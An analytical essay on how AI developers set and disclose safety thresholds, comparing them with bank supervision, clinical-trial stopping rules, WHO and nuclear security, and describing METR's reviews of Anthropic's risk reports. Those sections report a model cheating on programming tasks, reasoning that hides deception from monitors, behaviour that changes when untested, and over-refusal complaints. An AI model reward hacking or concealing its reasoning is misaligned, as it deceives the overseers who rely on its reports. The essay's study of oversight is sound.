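Investors and customers may even push a company to loosen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic released updated models with looser safeguards in September, after customers complained that earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer interventions over cybersecurity. This may have been a sensible correction, but customers had still penalised the company for applying safeguards too strictly. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios expected their statements to swing between optimism for investors and caution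 for regulators.

Rivals understand the technology, can test each other's released models and would like to catch a competitor in a breach. The press also compares them, as Axios did when OpenAI announced its August pause. It contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had maintained a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. But a rival that discovers a breach may find it more useful to treat it as an excuse for breaking its own rule than to expose it. If Larkfield has ignored its rule, its competitors can argue that following theirs would put them at too great a disadvantage.

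### The reaction to Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is a fairly good test of how much audiences care when a promise is dropped. The old and new versions were both public, so anyone could see that the policy no longer included the unconditional promise to pause.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In his view, the old safety levels had forced Anthropic to act even when this became expensive, or at least to admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, the company promises to make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and he agreed with TIME's report that Anthropic was dropping its flagship safety pledge.

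The new promises also have a gap, according to thezvi. Anthropic commits to making the full safety case when it has a significant lead, and to at least matching competitors that have strong safeguards. The policy does not cover a close competitor with *weak* safeguards, which he considered the most likely situation. Even the clear parts depend on how Anthropic compares with its rivals, so to check whether the conditions applied, outsiders would need to know what those rivals had found and done in secret.

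Evidence of any penalty beyond this criticism is hard to find. Nobody appears to have published figures for resignations, cancelled contracts or lost investment traced to the rewrite. Six months later, Axios still described Anthropic as traditionally more cautious than OpenAI, and the departing safety staff it listed had worked at OpenAI. By early September, Anthropic was close to filing for what could be a record-breaking share sale.

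The rewrite may still have hurt Anthropic. The public can't see when a researcher decides not to apply for a job or a politician quietly stops trusting the industry's promises. A growing company can lose customers and still report higher sales. Around that time, Anthropic also publicly opposed some uses of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so even a clear change in its reputation would be hard to attribute to the rewrite.

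But if the penalty was as small as it looks, the earlier research helps explain why. Anthropic cited changed circumstances, much as the presidents in the experiments cited new information. It changed its rule openly, as it had always been free to do, which looks better than breaking it. Disappointed customers also had few stricter developers to turn to. And a company can choose when to rewrite its rules, so it will tend to do so when it expects a mild reaction. The reaction could be much harsher if, after a serious accident, a developer was found to have secretly ignored a threshold.

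Under the new arrangement, Anthropic's Risk Reports can't block a release by themselves. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees this as an advantage because the reports' writers have less reason to play down what they find, and thezvi accepts that this should make the reports more honest. The same reasoning applies to Larkfield. If a finding of "met" no longer forces an expensive delay, Larkfield might gain only $2 million by concealing it, instead of $10 million, and an expected cost of $6 million would then be enough to deter concealment. Anthropic's admission in August about its missing bioweapon filters is consistent with this argument, since the company had already withdrawn its promise to pause.

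## How do other fields run triggers that the public cannot see?

Bank supervisors, clinical researchers, the World Health Organization (WHO) and nuclear regulators have all used triggers that depended on something the public couldn't see. Some worked well, and others let a known problem grow into a disaster.

| Field | Secret part | Who sees it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking | Supervisors' rating of each bank | Supervisors and the bank's leaders | The number and total assets of the worst-rated banks |
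| Clinical trials | Results while the trial is running | A committee independent of the sponsor | The results once the trial stops |
| The 2009 flu pandemic | The names of WHO's expert advisers | WHO | Case counts and the alert level |
| US nuclear security | Details of weaknesses at power plants | The regulator, the plant's operator and some officials | A rough indication of severity |

### A public trigger and a secret rating

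US banks are subject to a public trigger based on capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A 1991 law requires supervisors to take certain actions if a bank's capital falls below set levels (Prescott and Slivinski 2009, *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*). The lowest level is 2 percent of assets. If a bank has $1 billion of assets and $18 million of capital, its ratio is 1.8 percent, and regulators normally have to take it over within 90 days. Banks publish their accounts every quarter, so anyone can calculate this ratio.

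Supervisors also give each bank a secret rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors use judgement to set the overall rating rather than averaging the components. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?*, only the bank's top management receives the rating, and the law forbids the bank to publish it.

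The public can follow the health of the banking industry without learning which banks are in trouble. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, publishes the number and combined assets of "problem banks", those with an overall rating of 4 or 5. There were 60 at the end of 2025, according to American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending*. By the second quarter of 2026 the number had fallen to 47, the lowest since 2023 (S&P Global, 2026). The FDIC (2026) counted 4,238 insured institutions that quarter, so about one in 90 was a problem bank.

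Publishing a total without names hides individual banks only because there are thousands of them. If a bank with $200 billion of assets joined the list, the published assets would jump and reporters would have few candidates to consider. The method would hide even less in AI, because if a government agency announced that one of five leading developers had a model over a threshold, all five would immediately be under suspicion.

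### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. While interest rates were low, it put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, and California's regulator closed the bank that second day. These figures come from *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve OIG, the inspector general who audits the US central bank.

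The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank and knew about many of its weaknesses. In its 2023 review of the failure, it counted 31 open findings, or problems it had formally told the bank or its parent to fix, about triple the number at similar firms. A list it published shows that 12 of the 31 required immediate attention and that the oldest dated from June 2019. Only one concerned the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk, and supervisors had opened it less than four months before the failure.

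| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity 1, or strong |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about liquidity |
| May 2022 | Found the board, internal audit and risk management inadequate |
| August 2022 | Lowered the overall rating to 3, the first downgrade since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Planned to lower the market-risk rating from 2 to 3, but put off telling the bank until early 2023 |
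| February 2023 | Named the firm in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board as an example of "significant safety and soundness risks" |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had a formal agreement on repairs in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors had spent more than seven months on that agreement. The Federal Reserve's review describes a culture in which staff kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus while the bank's condition worsened. Some staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Earlier ratings also made downgrades harder to justify. After finding serious liquidity problems in November 2021, staff doubted whether they could reasonably downgrade a bank rated satisfactory in July.

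No number of open findings obliged supervisors to act, but one rule should have. From July 2022 the firm repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of cash. This violated a federal regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted the description of the shortfall as "operational". The firm's managers had also been rewriting their own triggers. In April 2022, when their model showed a breach of an internal limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the assumption about how long customers would leave deposits in the bank, which removed the breach from the model without reducing the risk.

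The staff who oversee the supervisors also missed the problem. Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington grade the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision, and they graded the San Francisco bank's supervision of large firms "Strong" for 2022. In practice, the same staff also help set those firms' ratings, so they were partly grading their own work.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Reserve Bank's board of directors. When officials discussed the bank's downgrade, they considered removing him from the board, but according to the inspector general they kept him on because removing him might have revealed the bank's confidential rating.

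Publishing what supervisors knew might not have been enough. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues for publication, suggesting that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank's investments and uninsured deposits. But the bank's accounts for 2022 already showed that the bonds it intended to keep were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, almost as much as its entire capital, and most depositors did nothing about it until March. The capital trigger was public and mandatory, but it didn't help either, because the rules let the bank leave these losses out of the ratio.

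The secret ratings weren't much better. By definition, a bank with an overall rating of 3 is unlikely to fail, but Silicon Valley Bank failed with a 3. It never became a "problem bank", so a published list of problem banks would not have included it. In the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), a witness told Congress that the bank's ratings often had no relation to its actual risks.

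### The economics of confidential ratings

The main argument for keeping ratings secret is that supervisors depend on banks for information. Prescott (2008) argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publishing the ratings would make this information harder to collect. Suppose a bank discovers bad loans. It would have to spend $2 million repairing the damage if it told its supervisor, but would face an expected penalty of $6 million if it hid them, so it tells. If the supervisor were going to publish what it learned, and the market's reaction would cost the bank another $10 million, reporting the loans would cost $12 million and the bank would do better to hide them.

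Prescott and Slivinski compare the bank supervisor to a police officer who protects an informer's identity so that the information keeps coming. They also explain why the law has to bar banks from disclosing their own ratings. If banks could publish good ratings, people would infer that the banks that published nothing had bad ones, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

The argument applies fairly directly to AI, because developers run most of the tests and could run fewer if the results might embarrass them. But confidentiality is worth having only if the people who receive the information act on it.

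Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, studies what happens when a bank's results are secret but the regulator's response is visible, for example because the bank has to raise more capital. In Berlin's model, the regulator can't punish a weak bank for claiming to be sound with anything harsher than that requirement, so to keep banks honest it has to excuse some of the weak banks that confess. If its checks catch 70 percent of liars, a liar has a 30 percent chance of avoiding the requirement, and the regulator has to excuse at least 30 percent of the weak banks that confess. If its checks catch only 20 percent of liars, it has to excuse at least 80 percent.

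Investors expect this leniency and charge banks more for loans. Berlin therefore finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's checks are inaccurate. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities are inaccurate too, so if an agency could see Larkfield's results and the public could see any delay to Heron, publication would more likely be the better policy under this model. There are two exceptions. An agency that could impose very large fines could get honest reports without being lenient. And if the only response were to limit Heron to thirty employees, outsiders would see neither the result nor the response, which is the situation Prescott had in mind.

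In bank stress tests, supervisors estimate how much capital large banks would have left after a severe recession. The US publishes the results for each bank, which helps investors and makes it harder for supervisors to go easy on a weak bank in private. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, think this pressure on supervisors may explain much of the success of the first US test in 2009, because officials announced beforehand what banks needed to pass, what those that failed would have to do and how supervisors would respond.

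Goldstein and Sapra also identify four drawbacks of disclosing stress test results. Banks that know each other's weaknesses may stop insuring one another against cash shortages. Managers may choose investments that look good in the test but are worse in the long run. Depositors may panic and start a run. Traders may do less research, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra would reduce these drawbacks by publishing industry-wide totals where possible, keeping the full test model from the banks, and announcing credible remedies with any bad news.

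Most of these drawbacks are specific to banking. Runs are the most serious, and Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed to one because about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. An AI developer that announces "met" may lose customers, but it has no depositors who could make it fail within two days by withdrawing their money. The second drawback does apply to AI, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test without making it safer. Goldstein and Sapra give little weight to trade secrets, because what one company loses by disclosure its competitors may gain. That gain is less reassuring in AI, where a competitor might use the information to build a dangerous model sooner.

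### The 2026 proposal to change bank ratings

In May 2026 the US banking agencies proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. They want the ratings to depend more on a bank's finances and less on its procedures (Federal Register, 2026). Supervisors would stop giving special weight to management, and poor risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 or worse only if it created a material financial risk.

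The failure of Silicon Valley Bank can support either side of this debate. The inspector general found that supervisors had concentrated on procedures and paid too little attention to the bank's losses, which supports the proposal. But criticism of the bank's management was among the earliest warnings, and a stricter standard of proof might have delayed the downgrade further. The agencies acknowledge research showing that the current ratings predict bank failures better than balance sheets alone. They also acknowledge that the changes could make ratings less informative, though they consider this unlikely.

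The agencies also say the proposal would increase transparency, by which they mean clearer criteria for banks, but ratings would still go only to a bank's directors and senior managers. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some commenters want the overall rating to become public after 90 or 180 days. Silicon Valley Bank was downgraded in a letter dated 17 August 2022. A 90-day rule would have made the downgrade public on 15 November, almost four months before the bank failed, and a 180-day rule on 13 February 2023, less than four weeks before. Publication might have forced the bank to raise capital while it still could, or it might have started the run earlier.

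The delay would also put pressure on supervisors, who would know that outsiders would soon ask what they had done about a bad rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) points out that outsiders currently find it hard to tell whether examinations are timely and robust. The Federal Reserve published its examination reports and letters on Silicon Valley Bank, listed in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*, only after the bank failed.

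### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A clinical trial usually compares a treatment with a placebo, and for most of the trial only a data monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports know which group is doing better. The committee typically consists of doctors and at least one statistician who have no part in running the trial and no significant financial stake in the result. The US Food and Drug Administration advised in 2006 that sponsors and the trial's doctors, as well as the public, should not see interim comparisons. If doctors heard that a drug seemed to be working, they might stop enrolling patients because some would get the placebo, and then the trial could not show whether the early impression was right.

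The committee can recommend stopping early if the treatment proves harmful or clearly effective. But if it looks at the data often enough, it will eventually see a large difference by chance. With five looks, each using the usual 5 percent test, a useless drug has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to make a difference at least once. Committees therefore use a stopping boundary, which the trial's designers write down in advance.

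Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used stopping boundary in 1979. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and the committee plans to review the data after every 40 deaths, up to 200.

| Deaths so far | Split that reaches the boundary | Split that would pass an ordinary one-off test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 to 5 | 27 to 13 |
| 80 | 55 to 25 | 49 to 31 |
| 120 | 75 to 45 | 71 to 49 |
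| 160 | 95 to 65 | 93 to 67 |
| 200 | 115 to 85 | 114 to 86 |

The trial can stop at any of its five looks only if one group has had at least 30 more deaths than the other. That gap is enormous after 40 deaths but fairly ordinary after 200, so the rule makes it hard to stop early, while the final test is barely stricter than it would be without the earlier looks. Across all five looks, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 percent.

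The Women's Health Initiative, a US government study, used boundaries of this type in a trial of whether hormone pills protected older women against heart disease. The trial gave 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and its designers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. An independent board reviewed the results every six months. Because the pills might increase the risk of breast cancer, the designers set a separate boundary for that disease. They also created an index that combined the main harms and benefits.

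By late 1999 the board had noticed slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women on hormones, but the increases had not crossed any boundary. In 2000 and 2001 the board nevertheless had the investigators tell participants about the increases and explain that the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. Women taking the pills needed to know this to decide whether to continue.

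On 31 May 2002 the board reviewed the tenth set of interim results. The statistic for breast cancer was 3.19, past the boundary of 2.32, and the combined index also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping the trial, about three years early. The decision was announced on 9 July, and *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* reported the results that month. For every 10,000 women taking the pills for a year, there were eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and seven more cases of heart disease, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

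The trigger worked as intended, and the evidence was public less than six weeks after the board's recommendation. US prescriptions for hormone therapy fell from about 91 million in 2001 to an annual rate of 57 million in 2003. The public may have drawn too broad a conclusion, since the women in the trial were 63 on average and later analyses suggested that the balance of benefits and risks was better for women who started treatment sooner after menopause. Readers could dispute that interpretation because the results were public.

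Committees can't always keep interim results secret. In 2015 Orexigen, the maker of a weight-loss drug, revealed results from the first quarter of a heart-safety trial through a patent filing. Patients on the drug had suffered 35 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, against 59 on the placebo. By the halfway point the totals were 90 on the drug and 102 on the placebo, and most of the apparent benefit was gone. The trial ended early, so it never firmly established whether the drug was safe.

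In many clinical trials, the doctors who decide whether a patient has had a heart attack don't know which treatment the patient received, so they can't favour the drug. Larkfield's committee, by contrast, already knew that Heron had broken into five mock networks when it decided whether those networks were faulty. Larkfield could have asked outside engineers to check all 40 networks without telling them which ones Heron had broken into.

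### WHO's unnamed flu advisers

On 11 June 2009 WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a flu pandemic and raised the alert to phase 6, the highest level. The indicator was public, since phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions and WHO was publishing case counts by country. But Chan acted on the advice of an Emergency Committee whose members' names WHO kept secret.

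The declaration was worth a lot of money to drug companies, because some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The virus turned out to be milder than many had feared. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and pointed out that the definition of phase 6 covered a virus's spread but not its severity.

In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, published in the *BMJ*, that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had also done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers. Nobody outside WHO could check whether members of the Emergency Committee had similar ties, because their names were secret. Chan replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decision and that secrecy protected the members from outside pressure. WHO published the names in August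 2010, after declaring the pandemic over, and several members turned out to have declared links with industry.

A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence. It accepted WHO's reason for wanting to shield its advisers, but called the secrecy a failing because it had fed suspicion. It recommended that WHO adopt clear standards for when a conflict of interest should disqualify an adviser and develop better ways to measure severity. It also recommended that WHO disclose advisers' identities and relationships when appointing them, and WHO now publishes their names.

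WHO should have published its experts' names. Doing so would have revealed nothing dangerous about the virus, and the secrecy made a defensible decision look suspicious. An AI company that asks outside experts whether a model has crossed a threshold could keep the test questions confidential but publish the experts' names and financial interests.

### Security findings at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects power plants and rates each problem it finds by colour. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. The public can read the inspection reports on ordinary safety problems. The NRC has withheld the details of security problems since 2004, because an attacker might learn from a full report which door or camera to target.

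The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a cover letter that tells readers whether inspectors found a security problem and whether it was green or "greater than green". The second label covers white, yellow and red, so a reader can't tell a moderate weakness from a grave one. The NRC also sends Congress an annual report, and the public version gives totals for the industry. At least once every three years, it stages mock attacks at each nuclear plant. If these reveal a serious weakness, the operator has to fix it or put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

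This is a good example of separating the status from the dangerous detail. It is hard to judge how well this works, because the secrecy that hides weaknesses from attackers also prevents outsiders from checking the NRC's ratings. No attack has caused a radiation release at a US plant, but attacks are so rare that a lax system could have the same record.

One case that became public was discouraging. In March 2007 the NRC received a letter alleging that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It passed the allegation to the plant's operator, Exelon, which found no evidence. In September a television station showed the NRC a video that one of the guards had filmed of his colleagues asleep. The NRC then sent its own inspectors, who confirmed the problem. It could have investigated in March, but had relied on Exelon to investigate itself.

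### What AI triggers lack

The hormone trial and the capital rules both set in advance the number that would trigger action, but the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank did not. AI developers also set warning levels for individual tests, but then make an overall judgement. They can also rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in May 2026. The sponsor of a trial may change its plans partway through too, but the change is easier to trust because the sponsor hasn't seen the interim results. At an AI company, the people who rewrite a threshold usually know how close the latest model is to it.

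A developer could fix this without publishing any test results by giving an outside body the authority to approve changes to thresholds, or by promising that new wording will apply only to models it hasn't begun to train. A model in development would then be subject to the rule that existed before anyone knew its score.

Trial committees also have full access to the evidence and no stake in the product. At OpenAI and Anthropic, company leaders decide whether a threshold has been crossed, although both companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside them. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that access is not enough. After the bank grew, about 20 supervisors worked on it, with legal powers that no AI assessor has, and they still acted too slowly. They needed a rule that required an order by a set date after a finding. A similar rule for an AI developer might require assessors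 to tell the public if they report that a threshold has been crossed and the company doesn't respond within 14 days.

AI developers have done better than clinical trials at announcing that a trigger has been met. OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra within a day, far faster than the hormone study announced its result, though it did so by choice. Trials have a stronger custom of disclosure when a trigger has not been met. A well-run trial publishes its results even if it never reaches a boundary, so readers can eventually check whether the committee was right to let it continue. A developer that finds its trigger has not been met has no comparable date by which it must release the scores, even after the model is obsolete and most of the reasons for secrecy have gone.

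Banking has a long record of outcomes, an advantage that would be harder to copy. Hundreds of US banks have failed since supervisors began using CAMELS, so researchers can test whether low ratings predict failure. AI developers have made only a few threshold determinations, and no AI-enabled catastrophe has yet shown whether a finding of "not met" was right. Until there is a longer record, outsiders will have to judge each determination by its evidence and by who examined it.

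## How does outside review of redacted reports work, and what has it found?

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages redacted, so the public depends on outside reviewers to read the missing parts. The company has set rules for such reviews, and since October 2025 METR has published several reviews of its risk assessments. METR has found mistakes, and Anthropic has corrected some of them. But whether Anthropic has to invite a reviewer depends on its own judgement of its models.

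### What reviewers see and what they must answer

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, a full external review starts after the company's leaders approve a Risk Report. Within a week of sending the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic sends it to one or more outside reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The public might therefore not see the review until 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic intends to work towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

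Reviewers see almost all of a report. Anthropic can withhold a passage only to obey the law or to protect a legal right, such as the right to keep the passage confidential. It can divide a report among specialists, as long as at least one reviewer reads each section. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers.

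Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and where they disagree with it. They also assess the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them are right, whether they balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they are material. A redaction is material if it bears on a point where the reviewer disagrees with Anthropic. Suppose Larkfield blacked out the fact that its committee had discounted five of Heron's break-ins, and a reviewer thought the committee was wrong. The reviewer could tell the public that the missing passage mattered without revealing what it said.

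Reviewers have to protect confidential information such as a model's design, cost or size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Employees provide a second check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report, but Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some material was highly sensitive. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But an employee who thinks a redaction is misleading can't prove it to outsiders without leaking the redacted passage.

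The policy also gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, counted from when it determines that the model is riskier, which may be after the model is already in use. If Larkfield had the same rule, began using Heron internally on 1 March and determined only on 1 May that it was riskier, it could publish on 31 May, three months after that use began. Outside review is compulsory only for Risk Reports, so Larkfield would not need an outsider to check this analysis.

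### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

A full review is required only if a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, and the 200 employees can complain if none of them does.

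But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Larkfield had this rule and its committee wrongly recorded "not met", that mistake would also remove the obligation to let outsiders check the committee's work. The rule also ignores every other threshold, so Anthropic could conclude that a model can replace the world's leading bioweapons specialists, redact most of the evidence and still have no duty to commission a review.

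Anthropic can also rewrite the threshold, and did so again in July, five weeks before its August Risk Report. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace is steady or slowing. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI has doubled the speed of progress but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. That is a sensible reason for the threshold, but a weaker one for postponing outside review, which would be useful well before any runaway began.

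By August, Anthropic had not judged any model to have crossed this threshold, so its reviews up to then were voluntary.

Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, regardless of what Anthropic has concluded about its models. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done this for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so for the next one. The policy lets the Trust request a private review, so outsiders might not know if one took place.

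### Three reviews by METR

METR's first three reviews covered different reports, and its access varied.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Private evidence | The unredacted report, an internal critique, a checklist of assurances and one staff interview | The unredacted report, an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions | A supplement on the evidence, the survey questions and an internal critique |
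| View of redactions | Justified | Justified, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage | None to assess |
| View of the conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the clearest success of outside review. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,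 and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers, to check whether theirs matched, but it interviewed only one before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. A reviewer in this position can catch honest mistakes but would have trouble detecting a company's deliberate attempt to mislead it.

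METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) mainly objected that Anthropic's tests might not reveal how Opus 4.6 behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. METR itself had found that the model cheated in more than 10 percent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on whether the model could do suspicious work unnoticed had problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. That was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

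METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic rewrote parts of the report in response. METR received the new version on 3 March and then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The May review covered the threshold that determines when outside review is required. Most of Anthropic's tests of automated research were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

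Eleven employees said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those last five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had "clearly" been answering a different question and counted the missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would be more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer.

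METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes bigger flaws in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 45 percent, Anthropic would have recorded 16 reassuring answers. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, so the follow-up could hardly have moved the result toward higher risk. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

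The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model was ready, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, which was that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction and AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

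METR published its review of the original report together with an updated review that anticipated two corrections to how Anthropic presented the survey. Anthropic would make clear that one person had not directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question. METR maintained its objections to the survey itself in both versions, and recommended that readers use the original review.

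### Why METR still agreed

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research. The March review had relied on similar evidence. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been on the market for weeks without a major incident.

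This kind of evidence exists only for models that the public can use. Millions of customers would not have tried a model that only Anthropic's staff used, such as Model 2, so a reviewer would depend far more on Anthropic's evidence. The risks from automated research are also greatest in this situation.

Timing was also a problem. METR began the May review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced the much more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A review that takes seven weeks can still improve the next report but comes too late to influence how the company uses the model in question.

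### Blacked-out passages and missing evidence

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's redactions. In 2025 it found that the redacted material would plausibly have helped competitors and that publishing it would have done little or nothing for safety. But it asked for a summary of some redacted evidence on how Opus 4 differed from earlier models. Anthropic added some details and said it had given METR an estimate of the increase in compute.

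In March 2026, METR reviewed five redactions individually. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", but METR would have said it also protected the company's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk.

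Without these judgements, readers can only guess whether a redaction hides a training technique or an embarrassing result. But the judgements cover only passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed. The May review had no specific redactions to assess, although Anthropic's case relied substantially on private tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The duty to mark redactions is limited in the same way, because it doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report.

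Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both reviews, as the two organisations were still trying out the process in the spring of 2026. It didn't use the veto. In March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and in May it changed nothing. Anthropic had also allowed METR to tell people that the reviews were under way. If a review had then failed to appear, outsiders would have had good reason to suspect a veto, which gave Anthropic a reason not to use it. A reviewer who knows about a veto might still soften a criticism, and readers would not be able to tell.

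### Approving facts without editing conclusions

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tested models that the companies used internally, looked at private evidence and wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself and says the companies "had no editorial control".

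Under this procedure, a company can keep a fact secret but can't change the conclusion METR draws from it. METR also stated at the start of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. This lets readers know whether the missing facts matter, and a company that redacted important evidence could expect METR to say so.

### Assessors inside the companies

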